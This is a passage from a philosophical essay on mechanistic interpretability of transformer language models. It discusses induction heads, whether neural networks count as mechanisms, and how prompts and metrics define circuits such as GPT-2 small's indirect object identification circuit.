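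Without a test, though, researchers could apply these verbs to anything. Anthropic's researchers tested for copying with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. If the matrix from tokens to logits has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises its own logits. But positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. Suppose there are only two tokens. The first lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the second's by 2, while the second lowers the first's by 3 and raises its own by 4. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 2, yet the first token makes itself less likely. The researchers accepted positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying "on average", which is probably how to read the verb "copy".

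### Order without timing

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes mechanistic explanation as distinctive in emphasizing spatial and temporal constraints. A transformer has a kind of spatial constraint, since the previous-token head depends on which positions are adjacent, but it has less temporal organization than it seems to.

The layers impose an order. The induction head can't match a record that the previous-token head hasn't yet written, and changing the record changes the match, so the match depends causally on the record and doesn't merely follow it. But heads within a layer can run in any order, and the model usually processes all the positions of a prompt in parallel. "Previous" in "previous-token head" means earlier in the text, not in time.

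An explanation of a network's output can also omit rate and duration, which Machamer and colleagues include in temporal organization. A heart would pump badly if its chambers contracted at the wrong moments, but a network's logits would be the same if a computer took an hour over layer 1 and a millisecond over layer 2. The explanation still needs the order in which activities depend on one another. That order is enough to satisfy Glennan's minimal definition of a mechanism, but not a literal reading of Machamer and colleagues' definition from 2000.

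### Routes that depend on the text

Mostly the same parts of the sodium channel interact each time it opens, but a transformer computes new attention weights for each text, and these determine which positions exchange information. Information moves from B's position to the final A because the two As match. If the last token were D, the induction head would attend to the start token instead.

The induction circuit seems to have one organization at the level of the weights, even though the pattern of exchange differs from text to text. Machamer and colleagues distinguish a mechanism schema, an abstract description of a type of mechanism, from the particular cases that fill it in. Their example is the schema for protein synthesis, in which DNA leads to RNA and RNA to protein. Cells make different proteins from different stretches of DNA, but biologists don't count a new type of mechanism for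 each protein. Similarly, the circuit's weights fix a rule for choosing routes, and the rule is the same whatever A and B are.

An attention head has a single activity only if one rule covers what it does on different kinds of text. Feucht and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7b that ranks third for copying single tokens and also attends to the ends of words. They suggest that it may copy the next "thing", whether token or concept, in which case one rule covers both behaviors. If the head instead follows unrelated rules on different kinds of text, it belongs to several mechanisms, and a researcher has to specify the kind of text before describing its activity.

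A model may also process the same text through several organizations of parts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models use different kinds of mechanisms in parallel, from simple heuristics to more general principles. Llama-2-7b is a modest example, since it can copy English words by either of the two copying routes.

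Attention weights alone do not show which routes matter. A head with nothing to match may give most of its weight to the start token, but the value vector there is usually small, so little information moves. Millière and Buckner therefore consider attention patterns alone thoroughly insufficient for strong conclusions about information flow.

### Generating one token after another

A single run of a transformer has no feedback, because each layer affects only later layers. Feedback occurs when the model generates text. After the model outputs B, the software adds B to the text and runs the model again. The text is now "A B C A B", and the induction circuit finds the record at C's position and promotes C. The termination condition of one run thus becomes part of the set-up of the next. The circuit can copy whole passages by repeating this process. For example, Olsson and colleagues describe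 induction heads continuing "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat".

The loop also changes which parts can affect which. A head at the new position can read the streams at earlier positions, but only as they were when they entered that head's layer. What the last layer computes in one run can reach the first layer in a later run only through the chosen token. This makes the token a narrow but important link in any mechanism that extends over many runs. Software often samples the token from the model's probabilities, so such a mechanism may also be partly random.

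One effect is that small differences can persist. When Feucht and colleagues ablated token induction heads in Llama-3-8b and prompted it to copy a Python loop, it wrote an equivalent one-line expression. Once the output first differed from the original, every later run had a different text as its set-up. An account of the circuit on one run would explain that first difference but not the whole answer.

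*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) suggests that one may describe computation that unfolds over time as a trajectory through a space of possible states. This could be a good way to follow a long answer, but one would still need to know which heads and blocks produced the change at a given step to explain why the trajectory turns there.

### What a list of important heads leaves out

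Ablation studies often rank heads by how much the output changes when each is removed. Suppose the induction circuit raises B's logit by 6, and removing either head eliminates the whole increase. Each head then has an effect of 6, and the two effects add up to 12, twice the circuit's effect. The ranking is correct, but it doesn't show that one head depends on the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts organized mechanisms with aggregates, whose properties are sums of the properties of their parts. A one-layer transformer without MLP blocks is close to an aggregate, because each head adds to the logits independently of the others. A list of each head's contribution would nearly explain such a model in full. In a two-layer model, such a list is not enough, because a head in the first layer can change what a head in the second layer attends to.

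The same two heads could do different jobs if they were connected differently. In the induction circuit, the record of the previous token enters the later head's keys, so the head attends to the token after the earlier A. If the record entered the values instead, a later head that attended to the earlier A would pass on the token before it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by replacing the first head's contribution only to the later head's keys, and then only to its values. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* states its hypothesis as a graph of a two-layer model and removes the edges that supposedly don't matter.

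A large effect can also come from a part whose activity nobody has identified. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablations of the strongest induction head in each of eight small language models. The head mattered for copying, but removing the MLP block in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect. In Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the block. The block might refine the copied information, or later layers might work badly without its usual output, especially since the experiment set that output to zero. A ranking by effect size would put this block above the head, although researchers can describe only the head's activity, in Machamer and colleagues' sense of the term.

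## Whether a network defined by mathematics can be a mechanism

One can describe the induction circuit completely using vectors and matrices, without mentioning a computer. The sodium channel, by contrast, is a physical object in a membrane. Some philosophers would therefore deny that the circuit is a mechanism.

### The objection

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mechanism is a concrete system whose parts exist in space and time.
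2. Engineers specify a network as arrays of numbers and rules for combining them. The same network can run on different kinds of chip.
3. A circuit diagram describes only what those runs have in common, which is a computation.
4. So a circuit diagram doesn't describe a mechanism.

Kaiser's view that entities are material objects supports the first premise. Rabiza supports the second by noting that computers usually simulate networks through matrix operations. Engineers rarely build a chip with one physical unit for each node.

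The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that relations of mathematical necessity are not mechanisms, because they don't depend on the causal structure of the world. A network's logits seem to follow from its weights and the input text in the same way that 12 follows from 5 + 7.

Another worry is that a circuit diagram is incomplete as a mechanistic explanation because it leaves out the hardware. Craver (2007) required such explanations to specify all the causally relevant parts and activities, without gaps or placeholders. Meeting this requirement would apparently mean adding what the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski calls an instantiation blueprint, an account of how a physical system carries out the computation. In *A problem for the mechanistic account of computation*, Haimovici (2013) posed the problem as a dilemma for computational explanation in general. Without the physical details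 the explanation is incomplete, but with them it applies to only one kind of machine and loses the generality that computational explanations are supposed to have.

### A running model is concrete

The argument's conclusion does not follow from its third premise, because an abstract diagram can describe a concrete thing. Hochstein distinguishes mechanisms in the world from representations of them and from the explanations in which scientists refer to them. The abstract textbook diagram "DNA → RNA → protein" describes concrete cells, and a circuit diagram can similarly describe a model running on a particular computer at a particular time. Machamer and colleagues accept a similar case, in which a biologist writes an algorithm for the steps from DNA to protein. They hold that the algorithm "becomes an actual mechanism of a very different kind" when hardware runs it.

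The same distinction answers the point about necessity. The sum of 5 and 7 is 12 whatever happens, but a calculator displays 12 only if its circuits work. Likewise, arithmetic determines which logits a set of weights implies, but a server's output is an event with causes.

This shows that a running model is a mechanism of some kind, but not that the parts in the circuit diagram are parts of that mechanism. The machine's real parts might be transistors and memory cells, with nothing that corresponds to an attention head. Rabiza offers two arguments for treating networks themselves as mechanisms.

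### Networks as mechanism sketches

Rabiza's first argument relies on Piccinini and Craver's *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011). Psychologists often give functional analyses, which explain a capacity by dividing it into simpler ones. For example, a psychologist might explain how people remember a phone number by separating storing it from rehearsing it, without saying which brain structures do either. Piccinini and Craver argue that a functional analysis is a mechanism sketch, meaning a mechanistic explanation with some structural aspects left out. Filling in those aspects turns it into a full mechanistic explanation.

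Rabiza applies this to networks, arguing that although one can define a network's inputs, outputs and algorithm without choosing a physical medium, not every physical system can run the algorithm. The system needs enough states that can vary independently, and it must reliably distinguish between different values. The functional description therefore weakly constrains the system's structure, so it is an incomplete description of a mechanism rather than a complete description of something else.

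Rabiza concedes that such an explanation is not causally complete. A critic could add that the constraints are too weak to matter, because if it is enough that some suitable physical system exists, almost any functional explanation counts as mechanistic and the label adds little.

The word "sketch" covers two kinds of omission. For Machamer and colleagues, a sketch has gaps that scientists can't yet fill, while a schema omits details that they could supply. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of protein synthesis was a sketch because it had no step that put the amino acids in order. The induction circuit omits the hardware, but engineers know how chips multiply, so in that respect it is closer to a schema. An MLP block with a large effect but no known activity is a real gap, and learning more about transistors wouldn't fill it.

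*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) reconstructs Piccinini and Craver's argument. Its main premise is that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations represent the same kind of dependencies in the world, which would make them the same kind of explanation. The obvious objection is that a functional analysis represents what happens but leaves out the objects involved. Rumana concedes this for explanations of general types of behaviour, because what happens may stay the same while the objects vary, and for contrastive explanations, which say why one thing happened rather than another. She defends the argument only for explanations that include everything that made a difference to a single event.

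A contrastive explanation, of why one thing happened rather than another, doesn't have to refer to physical parts. In a 1969 psychology experiment, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and later asked whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long to answer when it had been on the list and when it hadn't. If they had stopped searching when they found a match, they would have been faster when the number was on the list, so Sternberg concluded that they checked the whole list before answering. This explains why the times were equal rather than different without referring to any part of the brain.

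Most interpretability questions are of the kinds for which Rumana concedes the objection. Researchers ask why a model copies repeated sequences in general, or why it prefers "Paris" to "Rome". They rarely ask for everything that contributed to one output on one server. Calling their explanations sketches may therefore understate how complete they are, because it suggests that something is missing even when the hardware is irrelevant to the question.

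### Networks as functional mechanisms

Rabiza's second argument uses Piccinini's 2015 account of physical computation, in which a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is whatever the system manipulates, such as a string of digits, and it need not represent anything. The vehicles are medium-independent, meaning the rule depends on differences between them and not on what they are made of.

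Medium independence is a stronger condition than multiple realizability, which requires only that different mechanisms can do the same job. Transporting people is multiply realizable, because buses and trains can both do it, but it isn't medium-independent, because every such mechanism has to move people. Addition is medium-independent, because a machine can add using voltages, gears or beads.

Rabiza argues that networks count as mechanisms under this account because they transform vectors of numbers, which a computer realizes as ranges of voltage, and their organized components contribute to that transformation. He extends the argument to systems that exist only in mathematics, using Piccinini's example of a Turing machine, an imaginary device that moves along a tape while reading, erasing and writing letters. Its organized parts explain what it computes even if nobody builds it. On this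 view, a network relates to the hardware that runs it roughly as a geometric triangle relates to a triangular object.

Rabiza also concedes that the resulting explanation is elliptical, and that it holds for a real machine only if the hardware can perform the computation and does so correctly. He concludes that there are good reasons to treat networks as mechanisms for the purpose of explaining them, but he doesn't try to settle what kind of thing a network is.

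The comparison with a Turing machine is imperfect. A Turing machine's definition includes a tape and a device that moves along it, which are parts in space, if only imaginary ones. A transformer's definition has no such parts. The account also requires functions, which Glennan's minimal definition of a mechanism does not. People build language models to predict text, but nobody designed an induction head to copy. Its function would have to come from what it contributes to the model's behaviour, which researchers can establish only by studying the trained model.

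Medium independence is controversial. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley (2022) distinguishes two ways of understanding it and argues that the mechanistic account fails. Any account of physical computation risks being so loose that everything computes or so strict that it excludes obvious computers. This dispute probably matters more for brains than for language models, since a chip running a transformer clearly computes.

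### Training is a separate mechanism

Rabiza lists activation, backpropagation and error minimization as activities that a network's components engage in during training. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. The training software then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. When someone uses the trained model, its weights no longer change, and only activation occurs of the three.

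The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes etiological from constitutive explanations. An etiological explanation gives the causes that led to something, such as the rise in temperature that made a balloon expand. A constitutive explanation describes the underlying mechanism, in this case faster molecules hitting the balloon's wall with more force. Training is the etiological explanation for why a model has an induction circuit, and the circuit is the constitutive explanation for how the model copies. Backpropagation is not part of copying, just as the growth of the heart in an embryo is not part of pumping blood.

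### Layers are stages, not levels

The new mechanists hold that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and they call each step in this nesting a level. A transformer's layers are not levels in this sense, because one layer is not part of the next.

Craver's *Levels* places the activity of a part X at a lower level of mechanism than the behaviour of a system S if and only if X's activity is a component of S's behaviour. A component has to occur within the system and be relevant to the behaviour. In Craver's example, the contraction of a pool player's arm muscles is a component of his team's victory, because it contributes to a shot that contributes to the victory. His hair is also part of him, but it isn't a component of the victory. Likewise, a neuron's activity is at a lower level than a model's copying only if it contributes to the copying.

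Levels in this sense apply only within a given mechanism. Craver thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is at a higher level than a structure in the kidney, because neither is a component of the other's mechanism. For the same reason, it would make no sense to ask whether an attention head in one model is at a higher level than a neuron in another.

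Layers are closer to what Craver calls levels of processing, the earlier and later stages in a flow of information. His example is vision, where signals pass from the retina to the visual cortex. The previous-token head in layer 1 and the induction head in layer 2 are at the same mechanistic level, in the weak sense that both are components of the circuit and neither is a component of the other.

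One stage of a mechanism can cause changes in the next, as when the previous-token head's record causes the induction head to find a match. But on many theories of causation, a cause must be distinct from its effect, and a part is not distinct from the whole that contains it. Saying the first half of a sentence, for example, doesn't cause one to say the whole sentence. By the same reasoning, the induction head's matching doesn't cause the circuit's copying, because it is part of the copying. The matching does cause the higher logit for B, because that logit is the end product of the process.

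### From the circuit to the chip

The induction circuit can be described as a series of nested levels, from its two attention heads down to the hardware. This description treats heads as the parts, though it is an open question whether a trained network has one correct decomposition. The text is again "A B C A" with a start token in front, for five positions in total, and the circuit raises the logit for B as the next token.

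| Description | What happens | Relation to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Two heads together raise B's logit | |
| Head | The induction head finds the match and copies B | Part |
| Query-key computation | B's position gets about 97% of the attention weight | Part |
| Arithmetic | The model multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products | Part |
| Hardware | Voltages change in a chip | Realization |

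For example, suppose queries and keys have four entries each, and the query at the final A is (2, 1, 2, 1). If the key at B's position is also (2, 1, 2, 1), the products are 4, 1, 4 and 1, which sum to 10. The head divides this by √4 to get a score of 5. A key of (1, −2, 1, −2) at another position gives 2 − 2 + 2 − 2, which is 0. If the other four positions, including the start token's, all score 0, B's position gets about 97% of the weight. Each multiplication is part of computing the weights, which is part of what the head does, which is part of what the circuit does.

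The step to hardware is different because, according to Craver, hardware realizes an algorithm, and the two are descriptions of the same system as a whole. The voltage changes that carry out a multiplication are that multiplication, described physically, rather than a small part of it. Part-whole relations resume below this point, since the switching of one transistor is part of the chip's multiplying. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar view among mechanists, who treat algorithm and implementation as different abstractions from a single mechanism.

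The induction head need not correspond to any region of the chip. Software may split one head's calculation among many processing units and use the same units for both heads at different times. The head may still count as a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a mechanism's components can be spread out, and that one entity can appear at several stages doing different things. Craver gives the synapse as an example of a part without clear boundaries. It consists of part of one cell, part of another and the gap between them, and the organized behaviour of these pieces makes it one object.

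A head in a running computer would likewise have to be a scattered part, made up of stored numbers and electrical events that together contribute to copying. The circuit diagram describes a concrete mechanism if such parts are allowed. If every part must have a compact location of its own, the computer is still a mechanism, but the head isn't one of its parts.

### Where explanation can stop

A nesting like this could continue down to electrons. Machamer and colleagues say that explanations "bottom out" in components that a scientist, research group or field accepts as fundamental or unproblematic for its purposes. They list four kinds of bottom-level activity in molecular biology and neurobiology: geometrical and mechanical (such as turning), electrochemical (such as bonding), energetic (such as diffusion) and electromagnetic (such as the conduction of nerve impulses). Arithmetic is not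 on the list, but they expect scientists to discover further kinds, as chemists did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

Arithmetic is a reasonable place for interpretability researchers to stop explaining. People understand it well, and describing the hardware beneath it usually adds nothing to an explanation of copying. Engineers build chips so that different designs give nearly the same results, so the same copying would occur on a different chip. Stopping at "the head matches" would be too early for most research purposes, because "matches" stands in for a process that the query-key computation explains.

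This also answers most of the worry about completeness. Hochstein reports that Craver and David Kaplan defended their requirement that an explanatory model map onto a mechanism by saying that adding relevant details makes a model more explanatory, but adding true but irrelevant ones need not. In *Levels*, Craver allows that when different parts could realize the same behaviour, their specific details may be irrelevant and one has to cite more abstract properties. For copying, the abstract property is that the chip multiplies and adds correctly.

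The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a difficulty for generalizing over different materials in this way. Jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, share some properties, but Kim argued that we can't safely generalize from one to the other because they have different causal powers. But engineers deliberately make different chips agree on arithmetic, which gives researchers a reason to expect a circuit found on one chip to work on another.

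The agreement isn't perfect, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Two chips that add in different orders can therefore produce slightly different logits from the same weights and text. If two tokens are almost tied, the chips may output different ones, and the rest of their answers can then differ too.

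Explaining such a divergence requires looking below the idealized arithmetic. Rabiza concedes that the mechanistic strategy typically misses such effects, which arise from the interaction of software and hardware. He also gives examples where the physical medium affects performance, such as a large language model running on a smartphone. In these cases the hardware is relevant to the phenomenon, so a circuit diagram alone would be incomplete by Craver's standard.

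## Defining the behaviour to be explained

Whether the hardware or any attention head belongs in an explanation depends on what one is trying to explain. The new mechanists hold that a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, which implies that the phenomenon determines what counts as part of the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this principle to Stuart Kauffman's 1971 work on biology and notes that some philosophers call it Glennan's Law. The heart's valves, for example, help it pump blood and also make the sounds that a doctor listens for. The chest wall carries those sounds, so it is part of the mechanism that makes a heartbeat audible, but not of the mechanism for pumping.

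### Lumping and splitting

In 2007 Craver described two errors researchers can make when defining a phenomenon. They can treat several phenomena as one (a lumping error) or treat one phenomenon as several (a splitting error).

Psychologists made a lumping error when they studied memory as a single ability. Henry Molaison, who had lost much of his medial temporal lobes in surgery, could no longer form conscious memories of new facts and events, but he could still learn new skills. Researchers concluded that different brain structures support different kinds of memory, and they divided the category. A biologist who looked for a different type of mechanism behind each protein that a cell makes would make a splitting error.

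Both errors are hard to avoid at the start, because researchers often can't tell whether they are dealing with one phenomenon or two until they have found the mechanisms. Scientists therefore begin with a provisional description and revise it as they learn about the parts. Bechtel and Robert Richardson called this revision "reconstituting the phenomenon". In interpretability research, the provisional description is usually a set of prompts and a way of scoring the model's answers.

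### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually prefers "Mary", the indirect object, to "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how it does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They wrote 15 templates for such sentences, filled them in with common names, places and objects, and used both orders of the first two names.

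They scored the model by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

They also needed contrast prompts, which supply the activations that replace a head's normal output. These used the same templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so neither of the first two names is a better completion than the other.

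Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the logits, using a method they called path patching. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a contrast prompt, held the other heads fixed, and measured how much the logit difference changed. They then used the same method to find the earlier heads that influenced those with the largest direct effects. In this way they found 26 heads in seven classes.

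| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
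| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

The researchers tested several of these roles separately. To check that the name movers copy, they calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose scores the head raised most, compared with under 20% for an average head. In the circuit for repeated sequences, induction heads promote the token they attend to, which would be "went" here. Unexpectedly, the S-inhibition heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is produced.

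The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from prompts where one signal was normal and the other misleading. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is normal and −1 if it points to "Mary". The value of t is 1 if the name signal is normal, 0 if it points to an unrelated name and −1 if it points to "Mary". With a misleading position and a normal name, the formula gives −1.32, so the model should prefer the wrong name. The measured value was −0.99. With a normal position and a misleading name, the formula gives 1.32 and the measured value was 1.77, so position matters more than the name.

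When the researchers ablated every head outside the circuit, the average logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well on this measure, so we can't tell from the 87% alone which heads belong in the circuit.

### What the prompts and the score pick out

In the "indirect object identification" experiment, the templates, contrast prompts and metric together define the phenomenon, which is narrower than the grammatical ability its name suggests. Changing any of them could change the circuit.

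In all the templates, the indirect object is also the name that appears only once, so a model that follows the grammar and one that avoids repeated names would give the same answer. Wang and colleagues separated these two possibilities by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. This is a small case of reconstituting the phenomenon, since "preferring the name that has appeared once" describes the behaviour better than the original label does.

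The contrast prompts determine which heads the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing each one's output with its average over these prompts, which also lead up to a name. As with patching, heads that only signal that a name should come next therefore stay outside the circuit. Contrast prompts about the weather would probably have brought them in. Averaging over the original prompts, which all repeat a name, would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so a head that only signalled repetition would have seemed unimportant and been left out.

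The metric compares two names and leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. On average, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a probability of 49%, leaving about half for other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, far below 99.3%. Stricter scoring might account for the gap, since "Mary" can be more probable than "John" without being the most probable token.

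The choice of candidate parts also matters. Wang and colleagues looked for attention heads and left the MLP blocks running throughout. Ablating all the MLP blocks after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the task requires something in them that the diagram omits.

### Testing the circuit on a million pairs

An average can hide failures on particular prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the circuit with the full model on all million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 contrast prompts. The KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, although these were ordinary prompts from the original task. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit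 are usually inactive but respond to romantic objects.

The test changed the definition of the phenomenon in two ways. First, it used KL divergence, which covers the whole vocabulary, instead of the logit difference between the two names. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.48 and "John" 0.02, while the circuit gives them 0.12 and 0.005. "Mary" is 24 times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same. But the KL divergence is at least 0.41, because the circuit gives more probability to other words. Second, the contrast prompts could involve a different object and place, whereas the original pairs differed only in the names. Some of the divergence may therefore come from ablated parts bringing in information about the wrong object.

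The results show that the circuit accounts poorly for everything the model predicts on these prompts. They are weaker evidence that it fails to explain how the model chooses between the names. If the romantic prompts also gave unusual logit differences, that would suggest that the original set combined two phenomena. A circuit can pass this test. One for completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year had the same top prediction as the full model even on its ten worst pairs.

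### Similar circuits for different tasks

Two tasks that look different may share a mechanism. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) first found a similar name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model. They then studied a task in which the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. When they took the top 2% of heads for each task, 25 of 32 were the same.

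Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to select what to copy, but in opposite ways. In the name task, the repetition steers the copying heads' attention away from certain words, whereas in the colour task, other heads pass on which object the question is about, and this directs the copying heads' attention to what they should copy. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

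This suggests that studying the two tasks entirely separately would be a splitting error, at least for the later steps. The broader phenomenon might be selecting one of several candidates in the text. The overlap alone would be weak evidence for this, because the same head can have different functions, but the adjustment also had the effect expected from the name circuit.

### Different circuits for the same task

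Evidence also suggests that the name task groups together prompts that the model handles somewhat differently. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts in which the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John … John") and those in which it comes second ("John and Mary … John"). *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced circuits through sparse autoencoder features and found close agreement with Wang and colleagues' heads, but subtle differences between the two orders.

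Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found a clearer division by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. When a head attended strongly from one token to another, they looked for a small set of earlier contributions, which they call signals, whose removal would bring the attention weight below a threshold. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed more clusters, which corresponded to the wording.

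One of the name movers in GPT-2 small received very different signals depending on whether the indirect object came first or second. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responded to that mark. The mark can't identify an indirect object that comes first, and in those prompts the signals were more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

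A researcher who only wants to know which heads copy the name could reasonably group the two name orders together, but may need to separate them to explain how the name mover finds the right name. However, circuits that look different can compute the same thing, and Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit for one name order also works on the other.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

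Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran this kind of test on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, then a target word, then ten other words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them, and matched the bands for word length so that rare words would not also be longer.

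They studied five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They searched each model for a circuit three times per condition, using new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, tests each connection between heads and MLP blocks by replacing the value it carries with the value from a contrast prompt. If the output barely changes, ACDC removes the connection.

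The circuits differed with word frequency. In the table, overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Benefit to other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
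| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands in every model. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rare words were also larger. From these results alone, one might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The last column gives a reason to doubt this. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a strict core, the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections that appeared in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the others. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points in the condition the connections came from and by 73.3 in the others, or 97% as much. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by about one point. The connections that seemed specific to rare words were therefore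 useful for copying words in general.

By itself, the strict core had an accuracy of about 12% in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 88% for a full circuit. A larger core, made up of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of this gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last position with one from a prompt in another band. In the same four models, the output followed the substituted prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps between prompts from the same band gave almost the same result.

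Whole circuits did not transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of what the common-word circuits use. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the circuits are not all interchangeable.

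### How much of the network the test leaves running

These results depend on evaluating circuits at edge level, where the experimenter preserves only the connections in the circuit. Most studies have instead preserved whole components, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. A head that contributes one connection to the circuit then keeps all its outgoing connections, including those that the search rejected. Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the strict core in Pythia-1.4B by 85 percentage points. A badly incomplete circuit looks almost perfect under this method because much of the network outside it is still running.

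Wang and colleagues also got their 87% by keeping or ablating whole heads at particular positions. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ablated individual connections instead, which may be another reason why the same circuit did so much worse in their test.

### Would the method detect a real difference?

A method that never finds separate mechanisms would have given the same result. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other required it to recall an answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model.

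The search then found circuits for the two rules with an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they use different kinds of unit. It is less clear whether it would detect two mechanisms that share most of their heads, as those for the two name orders seem to in GPT-2 small.

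The researchers repeated the main comparison with a grammatical task, the choice of "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. The circuits again differed in structure, and the connections specific to one band gave other bands 94% to 99% of the benefit. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, and the difference in transfer between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models.

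This is good evidence that treating the copying of rare and common words as separate phenomena would be a splitting error. Circuits can differ even when the computation is the same, so differences between them are not enough to justify a split. But the study treated each connection as a single unit, regardless of what signal it carried or at which position. It could therefore miss cases where two prompts use the same connection to carry different signals, which is the sort of difference that Franco and colleagues report.

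The one real effect of word frequency was that the models' answers settled later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common words (61% to 72%). Explaining this delay might be a good reason to study the two cases separately, even though one explanation of copying covers both.

### Does the analyst create the circuit?

The prompts, contrast prompts and metric all affect which heads count as part of a circuit, so one might conclude that circuits are artefacts of the analyst's choices. On this reading, GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and their MLP blocks but no indirect object identification circuit, and the analyst has only used an experiment to pick out 26 of the heads.

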